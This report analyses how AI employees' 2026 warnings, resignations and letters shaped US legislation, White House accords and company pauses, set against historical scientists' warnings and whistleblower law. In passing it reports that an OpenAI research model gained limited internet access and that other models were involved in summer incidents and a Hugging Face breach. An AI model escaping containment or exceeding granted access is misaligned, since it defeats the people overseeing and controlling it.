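There is little sign that the warnings hurried Congress. On September 16, a week after the resignation, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" demanded a strong response. The letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the groups, asked for mandatory standards written by the government and compulsory independent audits. A day later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Congress did not lack proposals, since *Congress wrestles with AI development.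 Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported that members had by then introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Opponents also blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner. On October 9, the bill by Thune and Klobuchar still appeared far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

All of this counts as "discussed". The coalition used the insiders' warnings as an argument in its letter, but its members were campaigners, not officials, and they put the incidents first.

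### Why September and not May 2024

Jan Leike had left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about a million views in two days. Coxon was less senior than Leike but had 169 million views by September 13. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted at least five such departures or mass statements since 2023 and looked for what had changed.

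His main answer was data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Hardly anyone objected to them when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, but polls in February and March 2026 showed most Americans turning against them. By September, 64 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. That summer, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who are from different parties and had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new projects.

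Voters who dislike data centres because of their electricity bills don't necessarily fear superintelligence. But politicians could see from the polls that criticising AI companies had become safe and possibly popular, which matters more for their behaviour than voters' stated reasons. The polls cannot explain why lawmakers spoke out in that particular week. On the Sunday before, according to SiliconANGLE, Pachocki, who is far more senior than Coxon, had urged the industry to slow down, yet Reuters linked the lawmakers' statements to Coxon.

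Lichtenberg's other, less flattering explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can start by chance, for instance if a few large accounts share a post early. It can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right. The number may still be a sign of his influence, since elected officials respond to what their voters are talking about.

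The approaching elections pushed in the same direction. Hashim and Irwin described Democrats publishing one AI proposal after another in the weeks before the November vote, as they prepared to run Congress. Some of them would surely have done so even if no AI employee had signed a letter or resigned.

### From "hoax" to task force

President Trump first responded on September 14, six days after Coxon's posts, by calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On September 29, AI companies joined a voluntary accord at the White House. On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

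The accord followed the insiders' warnings, but they may not have caused it, because related work had already begun. In July the employees themselves described their request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". The advocacy groups' letter of September 16 also mentioned progress on voluntary agreements that gave the government some view of what the companies were developing. The administration could have extended that work to look active before an election, without having read either warning. The accord is a voluntary commitment, like the promises seven companies made at the White House in 2023. Before it was reached, the groups had complained that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

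The Super Intelligence Force started with a grade of "discussed" because a task force restricts nobody. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The grade for that step depends on whether the government penalises a company that misses the deadline. If it does, the deadline will have worked as a binding rule.

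The deadline also does not match what the insiders had asked for. The July letter did not mention auditors, and Coxon had made no specific request of governments. The groups that wrote to the Senate had asked for independent audits, but wanted a statute to require them. Two large developers had already begun giving outsiders access. In October Anthropic announced that it had given staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like its own employees', and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The order may change little for those two companies, but could matter more to developers without such arrangements.

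Trump's statements remained hard to reconcile. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

### The companies' own pauses

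After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). Nolan reported that the companies had paused training partly in response to the employees' letter.

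The letter was probably part of the reason for the pauses, but the incidents were the more direct cause. The companies said they were investigating what their models had done, which would have been a reason to stop with or without a letter. The pauses were also limited. On August 28, ten days after its announcement, OpenAI began to train a model that it described to reporters as significantly more powerful than any it had released.

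OpenAI next paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company explained that it had done so because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Coxon had resigned less than two weeks before the pause, and the attention may have made managers more willing to stop. But a containment breach might well have led to the same decision at any other time.

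Anthropic's delay is the most plausible effect of the warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei had signed the July letter, had largely agreed with Coxon, and employed several of the people who had confirmed Coxon's account, so both his own views and staff morale gave him reason to delay. Because he was also one of the insiders, it is unclear whether his employees persuaded him or he signed their letter because he already agreed with them.

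The delay was also small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, and its competitors had promised nothing in return. The July signers had described this problem: no company can do much by slowing down alone. The small delay supports their request for a government role, even though it makes the voluntary result look weak. One signer, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, had hoped companies would start designing shared mechanisms before the government got involved, but a pause by one company is not such a mechanism.

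Relations between staff and management did not improve everywhere. In early October OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom said, "I believe we were fired for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. This is only one side's account, but colleagues who were thinking of speaking up would have noticed it.

### Three bills

In October the news website Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic had endorsed its employees' letter in July but proposed a modest bill, which critics took as a sign of commercial self-interest.

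Members of Congress went further than Anthropic had. On November 19, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) set out plans that became a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs and Don Beyer are Democrats, and Celeste Maloy is a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act at about the same time as the draft, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws. By October, California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

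| Issue | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards before use, even inside the company | A licence before release | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of progress | Regulator can set them | None reported | None reported |
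| Republican sponsor | Maloy | None | None; Obernolte is not formally on the new version |

The SAFE AI Act has the closest link to the July letter, in which more than a thousand people who did AI research had asked, four months earlier, for tools to pace the automation of that research. The bill would let the Commerce Department's AI centre make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues called it the first bill to deal directly with pacing, and thought it would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research.

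The resemblance is only suggestive. The signers had asked for an international effort, whereas the bill would set limits for companies under American law. Altman and Amodei had been talking publicly about pacing, and the sponsors could have taken the idea from them, from the advocacy groups or from their own staff. A memo or early draft that cited the letter would settle the question, but congressional offices rarely publish such papers. The case for influence is still stronger here than for the Senate talks or the FRONTIER Act, because nobody has pointed to an earlier federal bill with a similar clause. Without the letter, a bill responding to the summer's incidents would probably have covered testing and containment, but it is less clear that it would have covered the speed of research.

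The insiders seem to have had less influence on the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues noted that its licences would in effect put the administration's existing approach to model releases into law.

For now all three bills count as "discussed". Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but Trump can veto their bills, and his remarks of November 19 suggest that he might. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Its emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. A version signed in January 2027 would start to limit the pace of AI research in mid-2028, about two years after the employees asked for the tools to do so.

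## Which channels and institutional positions got insiders heard?

More than a thousand AI employees signed the July 2026 letter, but members of Congress reacted more visibly to one researcher who had worked at Anthropic for four months. The older cases show no clear pattern either. Most of the warnings in the table below reached someone with the power to act on them, and only the Szilard petition clearly did not, so getting heard was rarely the hardest part. Insiders seeking restrictions did best when they could stop the work themselves, which few AI employees can do.

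| Warning | Channel | Position | Did the decision-maker receive it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Private meeting, through Sachs | Famous physicist with no post in government | Yes | Discussed, by a small committee |
| MAUD report, 1941 | Official committee | Scientists working for the government | Yes | Funded programme |
| Bohr, 1944 | Private meetings | Adviser at Los Alamos | Yes, twice | Rejected |
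| Franck Report, 1945 | Report to the War Department | Laboratory staff | Stimson got a summary; Truman apparently got nothing | Discussed |
| Szilard petition, 1945 | Petition through the Army | Laboratory staff | No | Ignored |
| Campaign against the May-Johnson bill, 1945–46 | Lobbying, testimony and the press | Mostly laboratory staff | Yes | Binding rule that lasted |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Official committee | Advisers with a legal mandate | Yes | Discussed, then overruled |
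| Pugwash proposal for sealed stations, 1962 | Private conference | Scientists with contacts in both governments | Yes | Discussed |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Conference and Academy committee | Researchers who ran the experiments | Yes | Binding rule that lasted |
| Cambridge Working Group, 2014 | Public statement | Mostly scientists who did not run the experiments | Probably | Binding rule for three years |
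| Mirror life warning, 2024 | Journal article | Included people working towards a mirror cell | Probably | Binding rule on federal funding |
| SB 1047 statement, 2024 | Open letter | About 120 current and former employees | Very likely | Discussed, then vetoed |
| Court brief for Anthropic, March 2026 | Argument to a judge | Employees of rival companies | Yes | Binding order, partly undercut |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Open letter | Employees and executives | Almost certainly | Discussed |
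| Coxon, September 2026 | Public resignation | Researcher, four months in post | Yes | Discussed |

### A private meeting or a public letter

Private access suits a request that one person can grant. Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee within eight days of hearing from Sachs. Bohr had better access than Sachs, but using it led to an investigation of Bohr himself. A private meeting also leaves the warner with few options after a refusal, because nobody outside the meeting knows about the request.

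Public campaigning worked against the May-Johnson bill, when Congress had to vote and scientists could recruit unions, farmers and newspapers to press its members. It failed for the employees who backed SB 1047, who published their statement after the legislature had passed the bill. By then the outcome depended on one person, the governor, whom their employers were also lobbying.

The Szilard petition was as slow as other petitions, and it got none of the publicity of a public letter because secrecy rules kept it inside the Army.

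### A seat on the committee

The MAUD Committee is the strongest example in favor of giving insiders an official position. It gave ministers costs and dates they could use for planning. An official position almost guarantees that officials will receive the advice, and often they have asked for it.

The General Advisory Committee also had an official advisory role, and nearly all its members advised against the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them. He could also take advice from Strauss, McMahon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee's report was secret, so its members could not appeal to the public as the scientists of 1945 had done.

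Those earlier scientists mostly held no advisory post, yet they defeated a bill that Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had found acceptable. Advisers have a reason to accept what officials already want, since officials can stop consulting them. Advising also gives a person less influence than having the authority to decide. Stimson was able to take Kyoto off the target list because he was secretary of war, whereas Bard, who sat on the Interim Committee, could only write a dissent.

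### Signatures and senior names

In June 1945 the advice of the four-member Scientific Panel carried more weight than the Franck Report, which seven scientists wrote. Szilard's petition a month later had 70 signatures but never reached Truman. Seniority did not help Pachocki of OpenAI in September 2026, however, when lawmakers responded to the far more junior Coxon instead.

The number of signatures seems to matter most when the signers can withhold something the recipient needs. About 3,000 signatures were enough to make Google drop Project Maven. It took only 50 at KAIST, a South Korean university that had set up a centre with an arms company. The researchers who signed vowed in April 2018 to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, which soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). A governor or a president needs much less from the people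 who sign, so a long list mostly shows that the concern is widespread.

### Staying or resigning

Members of Congress responded far more to Coxon's resignation than to Leike's similar one in 2024, so resigning does not guarantee that lawmakers will listen. Resigning also removes an insider who might have noticed the next problem.

Insiders who stay at their companies can also be ignored. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the New York Times reported on September 29, 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. In March, however, Judge Lin cited a brief by Google and OpenAI employees, all of whom kept their jobs while filing it, as far as anyone has reported.

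The two approaches worked best together. Coxon's former colleagues confirmed his account from inside Anthropic, which made it much harder to dismiss him as a newcomer with a grievance. Four days after his posts, Amodei published an essay that urged the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access inside Anthropic. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. Lau and colleagues note that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without promising anything similar. The timing suggests that Coxon led Amodei to act sooner, but Amodei had signed the July letter and may have been planning the essay already.

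### Does control over the work matter most?

Researchers who can stop their own work can present a government with a pause already under way instead of asking for one. The biologists' pause in 1974 left NIH to decide only how the work should restart. Kate Adamala's decision to stop trying to build a mirror cell similarly strengthened the warning about mirror life.

Control over research helps whoever has it, including people who think the work is safe. The influenza researchers who halted their experiments in 2012 resumed them a year later, unpersuaded by their critics. The Cambridge Working Group had very little control over the experiments it opposed, but the government paused them anyway, which it could do because it was funding them. Insiders without control can still get work stopped if the official they address has that control.

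Insiders' control also has to be nearly complete. Szilard's attempt at secrecy failed in 1939 because Joliot-Curie published, and OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon undercut Anthropic's refusal in 2026. Within a company, executives decide whether to train a model, and most signers of the July letter were not executives.

AI companies that try to pause together face an antitrust problem that the biologists did not. Lau and colleagues report that after Amodei and Altman made their pledges, four paying subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The suit may fail, but companies that want a joint pause may need the government's permission as well as its encouragement, whereas Berg's group could simply publish a letter.

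The claim holds for restrictions when a small group does nearly all the work and agrees about the danger. It rests on few cases, and the insiders in those cases had other advantages. For example, the biologists and the mirror life scientists both asked governments to give up little.

### Expertise and bargaining power

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that AI researchers have two kinds of power. As experts, they can persuade officials who lack technical knowledge, as Haas described. As employees, they can put pressure on a company that cannot easily replace them. He thought both had contributed to researchers' successes from 2013 to 2019, including the end of Google's Maven contract.

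Belfield judged AI employees' bargaining power by conditions taken from labour economics. AI companies sold products that needed constant maintenance, many of the companies depended on public goodwill, and skilled staff were scarce. Hassabis had said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around", so individual researchers had a lot of power. The lack of unions and the wide use of non-disclosure agreements weakened the employees' position. He also cited a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

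In an appendix he treated employees as a "veto player", meaning a party that must agree before a change can happen. The US government and company managers might both want AI companies to work on weapons, but such work would not become widespread if the staff refused.

That veto looks much weaker after 2026. Employees can at most veto their own company's participation, and the Pentagon can go to another company, as it did after Maven and after Anthropic's refusal. It can also punish the company that refuses. In Belfield's terms, the government found ways to manage without an agreement.

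AI talent may not stay scarce either. Belfield considered its future supply a key uncertainty and looked to universities as the source, citing the 1,000 PhDs that Britain was funding. The July signers thought AI companies might be close to automating AI research. If the signers are right, researchers could lose their bargaining power even if no new graduates enter the field, which would be a reason to use it soon.

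Expert authority has lasted better. Judge Lin treated the employees' brief as evidence of how AI researchers would react to the Pentagon's measures, although she did not need their labour. Belfield expected the experts' "window of influence" to shrink as the subject became less new and more political. It did become more political. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). So far this has brought insiders more attention from politicians, but also more competition from other people with views on AI.

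His distinction between bargaining power and expertise is still useful because employees have bargaining power over their employers, not over governments. An employee who wants a law therefore has to persuade the government mostly through expertise, unless the employer can be pushed into lobbying for it.

### What keeps insiders quiet

Secrecy law was the strongest restraint on the atomic scientists, and it kept Szilard's petition from the public even after Japan had surrendered. Officials could also silence an adviser without prosecuting anyone by revoking a security clearance, as they did with Oppenheimer. Most AI research is not classified, but that may change as military work grows. Altman wanted OpenAI researchers to track the Pentagon's use of the company's models, but they would depend on the government for the clearance to do so.

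AI companies have mostly relied on contracts and money to discourage insiders from speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and so risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Owning shares can itself discourage employees from giving warnings, since they lose money if a warning lowers the company's value.

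On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two days after it signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with outside evaluators. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by advocates for whistleblowers. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator. He also said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

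Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. Either way, the effect on colleagues may be much the same. Employees who cannot tell which conversations are permitted and which are a breach of trust have good reason to say less, and the three researchers said they feared this would happen.

Foreign employees have more to lose by speaking out. Someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers in the United States, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. None of the insiders in these cases is known to have kept quiet because of a visa, but anyone who did would be unlikely to say so.

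### Legal protection in late 2026

Much of what an AI employee might want to warn about is legal. Sayidali and colleagues explain that US government employees can disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but the law generally protects private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. California and the European Union have since added protections for AI staff, and Congress has a bill that would do the same.

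| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU reporting channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Proposed | Open; protection from retaliation since August 2, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Employees, but not contractors | Current and former employees, and contractors | Anyone with a professional connection to the provider, including contractors and suppliers |
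| What they may report | Breaches of the law; for some employees, also catastrophic dangers | Breaches of the law, or failures to respond to substantial dangers | Breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| To whom | State attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | Federal government, including Congress, or inside the company | The European Commission's AI Office |

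SB 53 lets any employee report a breach of the act, such as a false statement about a model's risks. Only "covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may report a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that nobody yet knows how many people that includes. A court could read the definition as covering one small team or everyone who works on security. The danger must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee would have to estimate the possible harm before knowing whether the law protected them.

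AI companies often hire contractors to test models for dangers, but legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised such late changes. "Illusion" is too strong, because employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their boards each quarter what disclosures it has received. But the state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large company. The act also omits journalists and outside evaluators from the permitted recipients of disclosures, so it does not appear to cover conversations like Korbak's with METR.

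A report is of little use if the recipient cannot act on it. The Institute for Law & AI doubted that California's attorney general had a clear mandate where a company had broken no law. In November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relied on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53. If the courts accept that approach, the office will have more power to follow up a warning than the text of SB 53 suggests.

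Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Its protections are broader, since employees would not have to show that anyone had broken a law or that a disaster would pass a numerical threshold. According to the National Whistleblower Center, employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court for reinstatement and double back pay. No employment contract could waive these rights. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of a vote. The January deadline for the other AI bills applies to these protections too.

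The EU channel accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, and the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets officials ask the sender follow-up questions without learning who they are. The AI Office should reply within three months, or six in exceptional cases, to tell the sender what it has done, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Protection from retaliation covers fewer people than can use the channel. AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, says this protection applies to people whose contracts come under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but may have only anonymity for protection.

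Outsiders can't easily judge whether such laws lead more people to report, because a confidential report that works may never become public. Coxon's warning, the most prominent of 2026, did not use them. SB 53 had been in force for eight months when he resigned, but it was a poor fit for his case. He worked on pretraining, so he may not have been a covered employee, and he was predicting what competition would make companies do, which is not the kind of specific danger the act describes.

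## Which framings and requests did governments act on, and how much was timing?

Coxon told the public that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives, but he made no specific request of lawmakers. The biologists at Asilomar described a much smaller danger and wrote laboratory rules for it, which NIH adopted the next day. In these cases, the request mattered more than how frightening the warning was. Governments usually acted when a request was specific, gave an existing agency something to do, and did not require officials to give up anything they badly wanted. The timing often depended on a war, an accident or an election.

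### The same premise, opposite advice

The physicists of 1939 and the Franck committee of 1945 both warned about competition between powerful states. The physicists said that a rival might build the bomb first and recommended speed, while the committee said that a rival would soon build one too and recommended restraint. An official could accept the committee's premise and still decide to hurry, as Strauss did over the hydrogen bomb.

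The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had the same problem in July 2026. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. President Trump could agree about the competition and still conclude that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

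The scientists at Asilomar framed the risk as an accident, which involves no enemy. A leak is bad for whoever runs the laboratory, and using weakened bacteria makes a leak less dangerous without giving a rival an advantage.

Politicians can easily agree with a warning about extinction if no request is attached. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of that year's extinction statement, which had asked for nothing that she was refusing to do. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, she praised the American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later, and within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

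The table compares three features of each request that might explain its outcome. It omits the Szilard petition because Truman never saw it, so its outcome can't show whether any of these features mattered.

| Warning | Framing | Did it suit what officials wanted? | Ready text and responsible agency? | Narrow request? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Enemy's lead | Largely | No | Yes | Small committee |
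| MAUD report, 1941 | Enemy's lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Funded programme |
| Franck Report, 1945 | Arms race | No | No | No | Discussed |
| Campaign against May-Johnson, 1945–46 | Military control of science | No | Yes, once McMahon had a bill | Yes | Binding rule that lasted |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Moral wrong, and a weapon nobody needed | No | Yes | Yes | Overruled |
| Asilomar, 1975 | Laboratory accident | They had no objection | Yes | Yes | Binding rule that lasted |
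| Cambridge Working Group, 2014 | Laboratory accident that starts a pandemic | They had no strong objection | Partly | Yes | Binding rule for three years |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Irreversible catastrophe | Yes, they were already drafting a ban | Yes | Yes | Federal funding ban |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Human extinction | They had no objection | No | No | Discussed |
| SB 1047 statement, 2024 | Misuse of powerful models | No | Yes | Partly | Vetoed |
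| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Loss of control in a race | No | No | No | Discussed |

### Do governments only hear what they want to hear?

Haas worried that leaders defer to experts who help them do what they already intended, and this fits the wartime cases well. But the claim becomes true by definition if the only evidence of what a government wanted is what it did, so a fair test needs evidence of its intentions from before the decision.

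In September 2026, a week after Coxon resigned, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. On September 19, according to Lau and colleagues, Trump promised that his administration would not "hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry. Ten days later he responded to the pressure by signing the accord with AI companies, which was voluntary, as the White House had preferred all along.

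The campaign against the May-Johnson bill is the best counterexample to Haas's worry, because Truman dropped the Army's bill after publicly backing it. But he had little at stake in the choice between two ways of running an atomic energy programme, since he would still have had the bombs under either bill. NIH also had no particular wish to regulate gene splicing before 1974. The evidence supports a weaker version of the worry. Officials don't need to want what insiders propose, but they rarely give up something they value highly because insiders ask them to.

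Having a text ready to adopt helped in almost every case where insiders succeeded. But being easy to act on wasn't always enough. Truman rejected the advice against developing the hydrogen bomb, though he could have followed it with a one-line order, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which needed only his signature.

### What a narrow request leaves out

The mirror life scientists described a catastrophe as large as any in the AI letters and got a federal funding ban, so a huge danger does not by itself deter governments from acting. The scientists had asked people not to build one kind of organism that did not yet exist, whereas the AI statements covered the main activity of some of the world's most valuable companies.

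Narrow requests succeed partly because they leave larger issues alone. In the early 1960s an American doctors' group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, treated nuclear weapons as a medical problem and published a five-part series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Much else pushed Kennedy and Khrushchev towards the 1963 test ban, so SEHN, an environmental health organisation, goes too far in saying that the group's efforts "directly led" to it. But the treaty's terms did match a complaint about health, since they dealt with fallout and not with the arms race.

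The Asilomar organisers left out biological weapons, and the 2012 review policy left out bat coronaviruses. Such omissions were not always mistakes, since a broader request might have achieved nothing. They do harm when officials assume the narrow rule has settled the larger question. In AI, a rule about containing models during tests would address the incidents of summer 2026 but not how fast companies should automate their own research.

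### What experiments show about persuading officials

Unlike historical cases, experiments can show how the same official would have reacted to a different letter, but they usually measure something smaller than a policy decision.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports the experiment most relevant to AI. Researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States, sending each a story, expert information or only some background on the organisation. According to the researchers' summary for LSE (2024), stories engaged legislators as well as expert information did. Arguments about ethical harm also did as well as arguments about economic competitiveness, in both parties. This suggests that warning of a rival's lead doesn't get extra attention from politicians, and that the physicists of 1939 probably got a hearing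 more because war was approaching than because of how they framed their warning. The study measured engagement with the material, which may not predict how legislators vote.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer arranged briefings on 16 bills for about 75 members of a Southern state legislature, and compared the positions legislators took with and without the information. In separate work, he found that when a member joined a new committee mid-term, their usual allies began voting with them more often on the committee's subject. He told the Niskanen Center that legislators take cues from whichever colleague knows most. An insider may therefore do better by convincing one well-placed member than by writing to all of them. Condon's work with McMahon in 1945 is an early example.

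Researchers have tested the effects of extreme claims mainly on the public. Critics of the extinction framing, including the editors of *Nature*, have argued that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction, and the University of Zurich reports that the apocalyptic headlines did not reduce their worry about present harms.

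That result does not mean that extinction messages move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and concluded that jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than extinction. The team works in advocacy and communications, so it has a professional interest in better messages. But the finding fits 2026 quite well, since Coxon's extinction warning spread when many voters were already angry about electricity bills.

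Live argument may persuade people more effectively than headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk on the subject at Harvard. Among those who knew little about it, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Self-described experts were the only group in which every change was downward, though there were very few of them. People who choose to attend such a talk also probably differ from legislators.

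Officials often hear, correctly, that AI experts disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they might not be able to control. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That shared concern could support an agreement on procedure, like the one at Asilomar, but a sceptical official can still quote experts who see AI as a controllable tool.

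### Did the letters of 2023 change the debate?

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 started the rise in news coverage of AI, which became front-page news in the same months as the pause letter and the extinction statement. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) analysed 5,846 news articles from the year centred on the launch. Coverage rose tenfold in the six months after the launch and turned towards dangers. The pause letter came four months into that period and may have strengthened the trend. The extinction statement came at the very end, so it can have contributed almost nothing to the rise.

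Six months after the pause letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the letter's organisers had failed to win a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. That effect is plausible but hard to measure. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, found that Republicans moved towards majority support for regulation between the two waves, but by then those officials had seen the arrival of ChatGPT as well as the letters.

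It is also unclear what the signatures conveyed. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of experts who signed the pause letter, observed that the letter became famous because their names gave it credibility, but that almost nobody asked whether they agreed with all of it.

### Do insiders exaggerate?

Insiders have a reason to describe their field as dangerous, because danger makes it important. The physicists of 1939 asked for help with their own research because of a German threat that they greatly overestimated. Nobody seriously doubts that they were afraid, but their fear also supported their request.

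Critics make the harsher charge that AI companies' warnings are a sales pitch. Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that people who say their product could end humanity are claiming that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio's *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar case. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026) that if the models are so dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. He said of the attention the warnings attracted, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow".

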